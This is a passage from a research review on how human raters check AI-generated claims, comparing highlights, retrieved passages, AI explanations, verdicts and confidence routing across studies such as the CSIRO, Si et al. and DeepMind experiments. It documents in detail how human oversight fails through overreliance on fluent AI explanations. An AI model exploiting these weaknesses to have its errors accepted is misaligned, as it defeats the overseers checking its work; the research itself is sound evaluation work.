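SuperPAL's 16% slowdown is weak evidence about current software, which can search a whole document with a large language model. The results for hand-picked highlights are a better guide, because they approximate what a very good search would achieve. They suggest that better software could save more time on the first few claims but would not make skilled raters much more accurate on errors of this kind. The study used only 100 clauses from one collection of stories, so it can't rule out a modest gain in accuracy. It also didn't test fabricated claims, or errors that raters can find only by combining several passages.

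More recent studies do find that narrowing the search saves time. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), raters took about half as long to check text when its citations pointed to short passages instead of whole documents. In one version of the system, the passage citations were on average 45 times shorter than the document citations. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people given retrieved passages worked faster than people given the full document and reached comparable quality.

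People may not use evidence even when it is easier to check. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers edited AI-written answers to questions about scientific papers. They trusted the answers less when the software linked individual claims to evidence than when it gave ordinary citations, but their edits were much the same. Time pressure, slow software and a complicated screen discouraged them from checking.

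Researchers still use highlights in evaluation. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) highlighted the 25% of source sentences most similar to each claim, up to 2,048 tokens. Raters did not see model verdicts by default. On difficult claims they could consult language models, but had to ask at least three if they did, so the labels on those claims were not independent of AI.

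### When highlights mislead

Average results can mask the harm done by bad highlights. In another experiment, Ramírez and colleagues varied the share of texts with useful highlights. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect labels. On abstracts with highlights that pointed towards the wrong answer, F1 ranged from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.72 for workers without highlights. The comparison is rough because the abstracts with misleading highlights may also have been harder.

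Highlights can mislead even when no search has failed. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models answer maths and reading questions and highlight the facts they had used, with matching colours in the question and the answer. Sixty-three students then judged whether answers were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student saw either only highlighted answers or only plain ones, and the wording was the same in both.

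Students with highlights took 47 seconds per answer on average, compared with 62 seconds for students without them. Those with highlights recognised 84% of the correct answers, compared with 79% for the other group, but only 55% of the wrong ones, compared with 72%. Links between an answer and its source seem to have made the answer look well supported, even when the reasoning was wrong.

Highlights therefore improve overall accuracy only if the model is right often enough. They raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points when the model's answer was correct and lowered it by 17.4 when it was wrong, so the two effects cancel out when about 75% of the answers are correct. Above that, highlights raise average accuracy, but people still miss more wrong answers than they would without them. This is a problem in evaluation, where the purpose is to find errors. The questions were short and students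 had at most two minutes for each, so the balance could be different for long documents.

### Highlights of suspected errors

Evidence highlights mark passages in the source and leave the rater to compare them with the claim. Other tools mark words in the AI's output that are probably wrong. These marks are closer to a verdict, and raters may take unmarked text to be correct. FactCC, like GenAudit, showed both kinds of highlight together, so its results don't show the effect of each kind alone.

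Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, studied error highlights in translation. Twenty-four professionals corrected machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. They worked under four conditions:

- no highlights
- "oracle" highlights on words that at least two of three other professionals had changed
- highlights from a model trained on errors that people had marked
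- highlights on words about which the translation model itself was uncertain

Each condition had one fast, one average and one slow translator per language, based on their speed in a practice round. Afterwards, all of them corrected a few more texts without highlights, which gave a baseline for each person.

No type of highlight made translators consistently faster, and differences between individuals mattered more. Compared with their own baseline, two thirds of those who used highlights were slower with them on biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two, and two thirds were faster on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. The researchers suggest that translators may stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, while an awkward phrase in a post is quick to fix.

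Sarti and colleagues also compared each set of highlights with the edits of translators who had never seen them, to find out whether highlights changed what people edited. The ranges below cover the three types of highlight. The figures for unmarked text are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

| Translators | Share of marked text edited | Share of unmarked text edited |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, saw highlights | 25–37% | 8–14% |
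| Italian, did not see them | 11–18% | 3–4% |
| Dutch, saw highlights | 20–26% | 6–8% |
| Dutch, did not see them | 22–28% | 11–12% |

Translators who worked without highlights still edited the marked text more often than the unmarked text, so the highlights did point to real problems. Italian translators who saw the highlights edited both kinds of text more than their colleagues without them. Dutch translators who saw the highlights edited marked text about as often as their colleagues without them, but made far fewer changes elsewhere. The Dutch pattern fits with people treating unmarked text as safe, which could lead to omission errors.

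Fewer edits do not always mean more missed errors, however. Other translators counted the errors left in a sample of 148 segments, with these averages:

| Condition | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited machine translation | 150 | 134 |
| No highlights | 98 | 101 |
| Oracle highlights | 44 | 120 |
| Trained error model | 99 | 134 |
| Translation model's uncertainty | 119 | 84 |

Oracle highlights worked best for Italian but were worse than no highlights for Dutch, where highlights based on the model's uncertainty worked best. With three translators in each group, one unusually careful or careless person could account for much of this difference.

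The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, for example by deleting a negation or changing a number. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these than translators without. Yet most said that highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several called them "more of an eye distraction". Even with oracle highlights, only one translator found them helpful. People's opinions of highlights are therefore not a reliable measure of whether highlights help.

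## What happens when raters also see the model's explanation or verdict?

Unlike highlights, an explanation or a verdict suggests a decision to the rater. People who get such suggestions from a machine often stop checking for themselves, a tendency known as automation bias. Lyell and colleagues, who ran the prescribing experiment with medical students, follow Mosier and colleagues in defining it as using a machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Its usual results are omission and commission errors.

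With this bias, some people look at less of the information that would expose the machine's mistake, while others look at all of it and still make the mistake, which researchers describe as "looking but not seeing". Software that makes raters open the source document may help the first group but won't help the second. *Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious disease medicine, cites an example in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. It also quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to think hard about what they have.

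### Gathering information and making the decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In claim checking, search tools and evidence highlights gather information. When the model gives a verdict, it chooses the label, and filling in the label on the rater's form nearly carries out that choice. An explanation is harder to place because it both analyses the evidence and reveals the label.

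*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) combined the results of 18 experiments. The more a system automated, the better people performed while it worked and the worse they performed when it failed. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. For claim checking, these results only suggest that showing raters highlighted passages should be fairly safe, while showing them verdicts should make them miss the model's errors.

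### An early test with ChatGPT

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared the two kinds of help directly. They had 80 crowd workers judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles with the aim of fooling readers, and each claim took at least two sentences of Wikipedia to check. There were five groups of 16 workers, and each worker judged 20 claims with one of the following:

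- no help
- ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia
- a short explanation from ChatGPT that said whether the claim was true
- both the paragraphs and the explanation
- a "contrastive" pair of explanations, in which ChatGPT argued that the claim was true and also that it was false

ChatGPT read the same ten paragraphs before writing, and the verdict in its ordinary explanation was right for 78% of the claims. On average, workers with explanations were about as accurate (74%) as workers with paragraphs (73%), and both groups did better than workers with no help (59%). Workers with explanations took 1.0 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for workers with paragraphs. The comparison changes when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

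| Help | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Contrastive explanations | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, workers who read its explanation were less accurate than chance, and 14 percentage points less accurate than workers with no help. The size of this overreliance effect is uncertain because the groups were small and accuracy on these claims varied widely from person to person. The effect wasn't visible in the averages because ChatGPT was usually right. Compared with workers who read paragraphs, those who read explanations were 8 points more accurate on claims ChatGPT got right and 19 points less accurate on claims it got wrong. The two kinds of help would therefore lead to equal accuracy if the model were right about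 70% of the time.

Workers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the subject and so trusted ChatGPT. Workers who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because they noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave details that confirmed both. Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. Current models probably contradict themselves less often, which would remove the clue these workers relied on most.

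The search also affected both ChatGPT and the workers. ChatGPT was right 80.4% of the time when the ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence, and 67.6% of the time when they didn't. Its mistakes were therefore more common on claims for which the workers also had incomplete evidence. This may partly explain why workers who saw only the paragraphs also did worse on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

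Contrastive explanations, which argue both for and against a claim, were meant to prevent overreliance while keeping the speed and convenience of ordinary explanations. They raised accuracy from 35% to 56% where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where it was right. Neither the 56% nor the 73% was significantly better than accuracy with paragraphs alone. Workers mostly chose the better-argued side, and ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim. For example, it supported the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins by stating it as fact, and opposed it by correctly ranking him fifth. Without the source, workers had little basis for choosing between the two arguments.

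*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a preliminary experiment in which 192 people answered difficult questions on subjects such as law and surgery. People who could consult a language model answered 69% of the questions correctly, and 73% if they also saw arguments for both answers. The model alone scored 75%.

### The CSIRO experiment

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, ran a larger experiment. It is closer to claim checking because each answer had a single source document. They recruited 162 members of the US public to check information that an AI system had extracted from three popular-science articles about threatened animals. For each article, participants judged five answers: the study's location, the digital technology it used, the threat to the animal, the main finding and the recommended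 actions.

The system, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B, had made no mistakes in its 15 answers, so the researchers also had it write plausible wrong ones. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong. For example, one article reported that feeding predators had cut attacks on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer instead gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

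Participants were randomly split into three groups of 54. The first group had the full article as a searchable PDF. The second had the three paragraphs that BM25, a word-matching formula, ranked highest for the answer in question. The third had an explanation from GPT-OSS 20B, which had read the whole article. The first three rows of the table are the published averages, and the last two are calculated from them.

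| Measure | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers detected | 74% | 81% | 41% |

Both kinds of help saved time, and explanations saved more. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.08), but raters who saw explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers when only 70% were correct.

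The detection rates follow from accuracy and acceptance. If a is the share of right answers that a group accepted and d is the share of wrong answers that it detected, then:

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3d

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − d)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. For the explanation group, d is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.41. The results are approximate because 30% was an average, but they agree with the researchers' own test, in which the explanation group detected significantly fewer wrong answers than either other group.

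### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

Compared with the full article, explanations raised participants' accuracy on right answers by about 7 percentage points and lowered it on wrong answers by about 33. Because there were more right answers than wrong ones, overall accuracy fell by only 5 points, with a gain of 5 from right answers and a loss of 10 from wrong ones. This drop was small enough to be due to chance, even though participants missed well over twice as many errors with explanations.

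The problem would be harder to see with a more accurate system. If 90% of the answers had been right, and each group had still accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones at the same rates, overall accuracy would have been about 89% with the full article and 92% with explanations. Explanations would have looked like an improvement, even though participants who used them still missed six errors in ten. The two groups would have been equally accurate if about 82% of the answers had been right. In practice, people may well become less watchful as errors become rarer, and so miss a larger share of them.

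The acceptance rate can also mislead. The full-article group accepted 71.5% of answers, close to the ideal 70%, but only because its mistakes nearly cancelled out. Out of every 100 answers, it accepted about eight wrong ones and rejected about six right ones.

Participants did not notice that they were missing more errors. Average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in all three groups. Participants who saw explanations rated their trust in the AI that produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those given the full article and 4.3 among those given passages. However, they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who accepted more answers concluded that the AI was more accurate, which could have made them less critical of the next answer.

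Passages did well by comparison. Participants who used them detected about as many wrong answers as those with the full article, or more, and took less time. But they also rejected 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for the full article. Irons and colleagues suspect that people rejected an answer when the passages did not contain enough to confirm it. If raters did the same when evaluating a summarising system, the system would look less faithful than it is.

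### Answers that draw on several passages

The researchers also compared simple answers, such as the location of the study, with answers that were lists or summaries. For simple answers, the kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, participants given the full article were significantly more accurate than those given explanations, who accepted far more of these answers than the other two groups. Participants given passages were also less accurate than those given the full article, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

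A reader can easily reject a wrong location because one sentence of the article gives the right one. Checking a list of threats to an animal requires finding each threat in the article, which makes it tempting to rely on a fluent explanation instead. However, the medical students in the prescribing experiment made about as many omission and commission errors in complex scenarios as in simple ones. Irons and colleagues present their comparison as exploratory, so it is a reason to test summaries of long documents but doesn't establish a result about them.

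### How far the CSIRO results carry over

The participants were lay people with little stake in the quality of the data. Professional raters may be less willing to accept an explanation. The articles were short and written for the general public, so the full-article group could find what they needed much more easily than a rater with a novel or a patient's medical notes. With longer sources, passages and explanations would probably save more time, and three passages would cover a smaller share of the text.

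Two of the groups also had no access to the full article. Participants with explanations could check an answer only against what the model's explanation included, so their poor detection rate may reflect a lack of evidence as much as a willingness to defer. The assistance tools that raters commonly use at least make the source available.

The prompt for the explanations told GPT-OSS 20B to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether the answer was right or wrong. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those objections. Participants, however, had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. A model asked for an honest verdict would have defended fewer wrong answers, so people using one would probably catch more than 41% of errors. The 41% figure is better evidence of how often people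 catch errors when the explanation is wrong.

The researchers, however, excluded articles that participants finished in under 30 seconds or without opening the help, and they replaced anyone who did either on two or more articles. The overreliance they measured therefore came from people who had at least looked at the explanations. In ordinary work, some raters might not look at them.

### When the evidence is within reach

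Showing raters the source next to the explanation may not fully protect them from a wrong explanation. In Si and colleagues' study, people who saw both scored 43% on claims where ChatGPT was wrong, compared with 35% for those who saw only explanations and 54% for those who saw only paragraphs. With groups of this size, the group that saw both did not differ significantly from either of the others. It also took 2.7 minutes per claim, so adding the explanation saved no time once people had the paragraphs to read.

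*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found a more encouraging result. The study gave 208 crowd workers eight claims each, with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could click to open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the rest saw no explanation. For each claim, all participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

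Participants used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts when they saw no explanations, 39.5% when they saw explanations of the verdict, and 32.1% when they saw explanations of the uncertainty. These differences were not significant, but explanations reduced checking. 83% of participants without explanations opened all the evidence, compared with 57% and 55% of those with the two kinds of explanation. Participants who trusted the AI more also reported using the evidence less.

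This task differs somewhat from a rater's, because participants could choose "do more research" when a verdict was doubtful, whereas a rater has to settle on a label. Every participant also saw a verdict, so the experiment tests only what an explanation adds to one. In early trials, Warren and colleagues had asked people to decide whether claims were true, with no time limit, and found that participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and set a five-minute limit to draw attention to the AI. Ignoring the AI is harder when the source is a book, because a book takes much longer to read in full than two short documents.

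Even thorough checking may not undo the influence of a verdict the rater has already seen. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to difficult questions and then research them online. Afterwards, the freelancers were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Unlike automation bias, which would lead people to skip the research, confirmation bias can affect people who do it, because they may search for support for the answer and find some.

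The same researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people using a language model had outperformed both people and models working alone. They argue that the gains may have come from a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This strategy works well for getting answers, but in evaluation it makes human labels independent only on the claims people find easy, because raters copy the model on the hard ones.

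Other recent studies disagree about the effect of explanations. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of advice from AI that combines several kinds of data, explanations also made people follow the advice more often, and the increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference.

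The clearest counterexample is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model answered 60% of the questions correctly. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, but those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%. The group that saw explanations agreed with 89.2% of the model's correct answers and reached the right answer on 47.5% of the questions the model got wrong, the highest rate of any group in the experiment.

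The most likely reason for the difference is how easy the explanation was to check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can follow the model's reasoning step by step and find the flaw. An explanation of what a long document says depends on passages the reader may not have seen, so it can be logical and still leave out the sentence that contradicts it. Even on the LSAT, people left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since compared forms of assistance in evaluation work itself, which the next section covers.

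### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Comparing groups shows how much accuracy a verdict costs on average, but not which raters changed their minds. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that do. The rater first labels a claim alone, then sees the verdict and gives a final label. The measures use only claims on which either the first label or the verdict was right, but not both:

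- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of claims on which the rater switched to the right label, out of those where the first label was wrong and the verdict was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of claims on which the rater kept the right label, out of those where the first label was right and the verdict was wrong.

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a rater who always knew when to follow the machine would score 1 on each. A rater who always defers to the machine scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while one who ignores it scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

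Suppose that raters label 100 claims as supported or not supported, and that the model's verdict is right on 80. Working alone, each rater is right on 85. The claims then fall into four groups:

| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First label right | 70 | 15 |
| First label wrong | 10 | 5 |

RAIR depends on the 10 claims at the bottom left, and RSR on the 15 at the top right. The next table shows three raters with the same first labels who react differently to the verdicts. None of them changes a label that matches the verdict.

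| | Switches to a right verdict | Resists a wrong verdict | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy | Labels that match the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 8 of 10 | 6 of 15 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 84% | 92% |
| Rater B | 2 of 10 | 12 of 15 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 84% | 80% |
| Rater C | 10 of 10 | 0 of 15 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 80% | 100% |

Raters A and B are equally accurate, and both are within a point of their score without help. But rater A now catches only 6 of the model's 20 errors, compared with 15 alone, while rater B catches 12. If researchers used A's labels to score the model, it would appear to be 92% accurate instead of 80%, and with C's labels it would appear to be perfect. B's labels happen to give the right figure, because B misses 8 of the model's errors and wrongly rejects 8 of its correct answers.

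Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, and the AI's advice was wrong on half of them by design. Half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. The highlights raised RAIR from 0.30 to 0.39, while RSR hardly changed (0.72 and 0.69), so people used good advice more often without becoming noticeably worse at resisting bad advice. However, participants were right only about 55% of the time on their own, so many of their first answers must have been guesses.

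In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one (RAIR) more often with example-based explanations than with explanations that pointed to important features of the case. But they kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong (RSR) less often with examples than with no explanation. A single accuracy score would have mixed the two effects.

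The measures exclude the five claims in the example that the rater and the model both got wrong, since nobody can tell whether the verdict influenced the final label. But a verdict that confirms a rater's mistake may still do harm by removing a reason to look again. The measures can also depend on very few claims. In the example, one more switch by rater A would raise RAIR by 0.10, so a project would need many more than 100 claims to compare individual raters.

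These measures also require a label from the rater before the verdict is shown. Neither Si and colleagues nor Irons and colleagues collected one, so the measures can't be calculated from their experiments. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did ask for an initial answer first, but 20 of the 22 relied on lay people. Asking for a first label also changes the task, since deciding before seeing the verdict is itself a proposed remedy for deference. Raters who see the verdict from the start may resist it less often than these measures suggest.

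## Which parts of the AI's output should raters see, and on which claims?

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of showing raters the output of a single AI checker. Because the checker was more accurate overall than the raters, the researchers reserved human judgment for claims on which the checker's confidence was low. They then tested which parts of its output helped raters judge those claims.

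### The task and the checker

The test set contained 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. An example, from an answer about green lakes, is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Raters searched the web to decide whether each sentence was accurate. They had no source document, so they judged truth rather than faithfulness to a source. Three other people with special training in fact-checking also labelled each sentence, and their majority label became the gold label.

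The checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, and picked out word-for-word quotations from the results. Then it explained what the quotations showed about each claim and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. Each step produced a separate piece of text, so the researchers could show raters some pieces and hide others.

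The checker ran 50 times on every sentence. A program discarded outputs that broke the format rules, which left about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the AI's label, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the confidence score. If 24 of 33 outputs called a sentence accurate, the label was "accurate" and the confidence 73%. With only two possible verdicts, the score can't fall below 50%. The score measures how consistent the model is, which is useful only if consistent verdicts are right more often, as they were in this test set.

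### Routing by confidence

Routing by confidence means accepting the AI's label when its confidence is above a threshold and asking people to judge the rest. To see whether this would help, Jain and colleagues first had 475 crowd workers label the whole set without assistance, with an average of 5.5 labels per sentence.

| Source of the label | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
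| Majority vote of raters | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI above 62% confidence, majority vote for the rest | 89.3% |

With 33 usable outputs, a split of 21 to 12 gives a confidence of 64%, so the AI's label stands. A split of 20 to 13 gives 61%, and the sentence goes to people. Only 280 sentences did. On those, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. If s is the share of claims that people judge, and h and a are the accuracy of the people and the AI on that share, then:

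gain over the AI alone = s × (h − a)

On this test set, the gain was 0.146 × (0.713 − 0.605), or 1.6 percentage points. It was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure it, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new sentences.

Routing also leaves the checker's confident mistakes uncorrected. The checker mislabelled about 236 sentences, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 that people judged. Nobody reviewed the other 125, so even perfect raters would have brought the combined accuracy to only 93.5%.

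The combined labels are a reasonable way to measure how often Gemini's answers are wrong. But 85% of them are the checker's own verdicts, so they cannot serve as gold labels for testing the checker. To test its checker, a project also needs people to label some of the high-confidence claims without seeing the verdicts.

### Ten conditions on the uncertain sentences

For the main comparison, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten separate groups that averaged 72 people. One group worked without assistance. The others saw one of these displays:

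- search results only
- search results with the quotations that the checker had selected
- one of six combinations of explanation, verdict and confidence score, in which the explanation always came with the quotations
- two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not

The first two are evidence-only assistance. Every display carried a warning that the information might be misleading.

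The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences. "Higher" and "lower" mean a statistically significant difference from raters without assistance. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right (about 169) | AI verdict wrong (about 111) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
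| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict and confidence score | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, explanation and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| The same with a confidence score | No clear change | 84% | Lower |
| Two opposed outputs | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Quotations with search results were the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. They raised accuracy by 8 points where the verdict was right and did not measurably lower it where the verdict was wrong. Explanations with verdicts raised accuracy by about 15 points where the verdict was right and lowered it by about 16 where it was wrong. Si and colleagues and the CSIRO researchers also found this overreliance, but here it occurred on claims where the AI's own confidence score indicated that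 the verdict might be wrong.

Showing raters the checker's low confidence did not protect them from its mistakes. Its confidence was no higher than 62% on any sentence in this set, yet raters who saw its verdict and confidence score did significantly worse on the sentences it got wrong than raters with no assistance. Raters who saw only the verdict also did worse, but the difference fell just short of significance.

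The quotations came from the search results, so raters who saw only the results already had much of the same text. The checker added the choice of what to quote, which may be the useful part of its work, although the difference between the two groups was not itself significant.

The best display depends on which claims people judge. Compared with quotations alone, showing the explanation and verdict raised raters' accuracy by about 7 points when the checker was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. If raters reacted the same way to all claims, the fuller display would improve accuracy wherever the checker was right more than about 74% of the time. The checker was right on 87.7% of the full set but only 60.5% of the uncertain sentences. A team that tests displays on all its claims could therefore choose one that makes raters less accurate on the claims it later sends them.

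Jain and colleagues also tried varying the display by confidence level, showing raters fuller output for sentences in the middle range. This did not improve the combined accuracy, probably because the AI alone was still more accurate than assisted raters on those sentences.

### How strong the evidence is

The harm from explanations with verdicts is well supported (p < 0.001). The benefit of quotations is less certain, because its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons with the same unassisted group. Quotations did significantly better than the opposed outputs and a verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than any of the other six displays.

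The finding of no harm is also imprecise, because it is based on about 111 sentences. Judging by the standard errors the paper reports for similar comparisons, the true effect of quotations on the checker's mistakes could be anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 11.

Jain and colleagues point out that they sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the evidence was good. An AI checker can find the right web page and then misread it. In such cases, raters who saw only the quotations had good evidence and didn't see the mistaken verdict. That is an advantage of hiding the verdict, but it doesn't show that people can resist bad evidence. To test that, researchers would need to analyze separately the cases in which the quotations were misleading or incomplete.

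All nine displays made raters slower. Search results alone took the longest, and quotations added considerable time, possibly because people opened the linked pages. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from the extra effort that quotations prompted. Si and colleagues and the CSIRO researchers had found that explanations saved time, but their comparison groups had paragraphs or a full article to read. In this study, the comparison group could stop searching whenever they liked.

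### Bonuses and opposing arguments

Paying raters for accuracy did not make them more resistant to the checker's mistakes, which suggests that their overreliance did not come from laziness. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly wage if they got at least 80% of their labels right. Among unassisted raters, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the checker got wrong from about 61% to 67%, which was barely significant. But raters who were offered the bonus and saw explanations and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters offered the same bonus.

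The evidence for showing quotations was also weaker when raters were offered a bonus. Raters with quotations and a bonus scored 72.4% on the 280 sentences, compared with 68.9% for those with only a bonus, but the difference was not significant. The comparison isn't exact, because the assisted groups worked a week after the unassisted one.

The display with two opposed outputs was a simple form of debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. It avoided overreliance, but accuracy was the lowest of any group, at 64.9%. Raters may have ignored it, since they had twice as much to read as with the next longest display. The researchers also had not trained the checker to argue for a side, so a system built for debate might do better.

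Offering a choice of answers can also fail to prevent overreliance. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) showed raters up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and without confidence scores. On questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, the raters' majority vote was right 20.6% of the time with this help and 36.7% without it. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters rarely picked the right one (only 11% of the time on one set of questions, about deception by AI systems). The groups were not randomly assigned, so differences between them could explain some of the drop in accuracy, but the drop is large.

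### What practice changed

The best combined accuracy in the DeepMind study was 91.3%, up from 89.3% with unassisted votes (p = 0.001). Jain and colleagues reached it by replacing those votes with new ones from 264 people who saw the quotation display. They collected about six labels for each of the less certain sentences. On the 280 sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 84.5%.

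But this run was open to everyone who had taken part before, so it compared raters who had assistance and often some practice with raters from the first wave who had neither. A third wave of experiments, with about 471 raters per condition from the same pool, shows how much that matters.

| What raters saw in the third wave | Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences | Accuracy of the routed combination |
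|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | No clear change | 90.5% |
| Quotations, explanation and verdict | No clear change | 89.3% |
| The same with a confidence score | 70.0% | 88.9% |

Unassisted raters now scored 74.1% on the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave. This gain of almost 7 points is slightly larger than the 6 points that quotations had added for less practised raters. Quotations no longer helped, and the fullest display made raters score significantly worse (p = 0.004).

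Raters with practice therefore achieve half of the two-point improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% without any assistance. The other half may not be due to the quotations either, because the third wave had only 3.6 labels per sentence and a majority vote is usually more accurate with more labels. Within the third wave, where the conditions ran side by side, quotations raised the combined figure by 0.2 points.

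The researchers plausibly attribute the improvement to practice, but they compared waves of raters instead of following individuals. Weaker raters may have dropped out. Some raters had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and some may have seen the same sentences before. The size of the improvement on the full set is also uncertain. Individual accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the majority vote's accuracy reached 85.8%, but the paper gives the first wave's majority-vote accuracy as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another.

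A display that helps new raters in a pilot may not help the same people a few months later, or may hold them back. Long annotation projects therefore need to keep measuring its effect by continuing to give some raters no assistance and comparing the groups on claims with known answers.

### From web search to one long document

Quotations could be either more or less useful for checking a claim against a long document than for this task. A web rater who doubts a quotation can run another search and will often find the same fact on several sites. A novel or a patient's notes may contain the decisive sentence only once. If the software misses it, the rater has to read on, and quotations could discourage that. On the other hand, good quotations would save far more reading in a long document than on the web, where a search engine already spares raters much of it.

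Negative labels also differ, because raters can often find a source on the web that disproves a false claim, whereas a long document may never mention the claim. The DeepMind results are not much help with unmentioned claims, because the researchers counted "unsupported" and "inaccurate" as the same answer.

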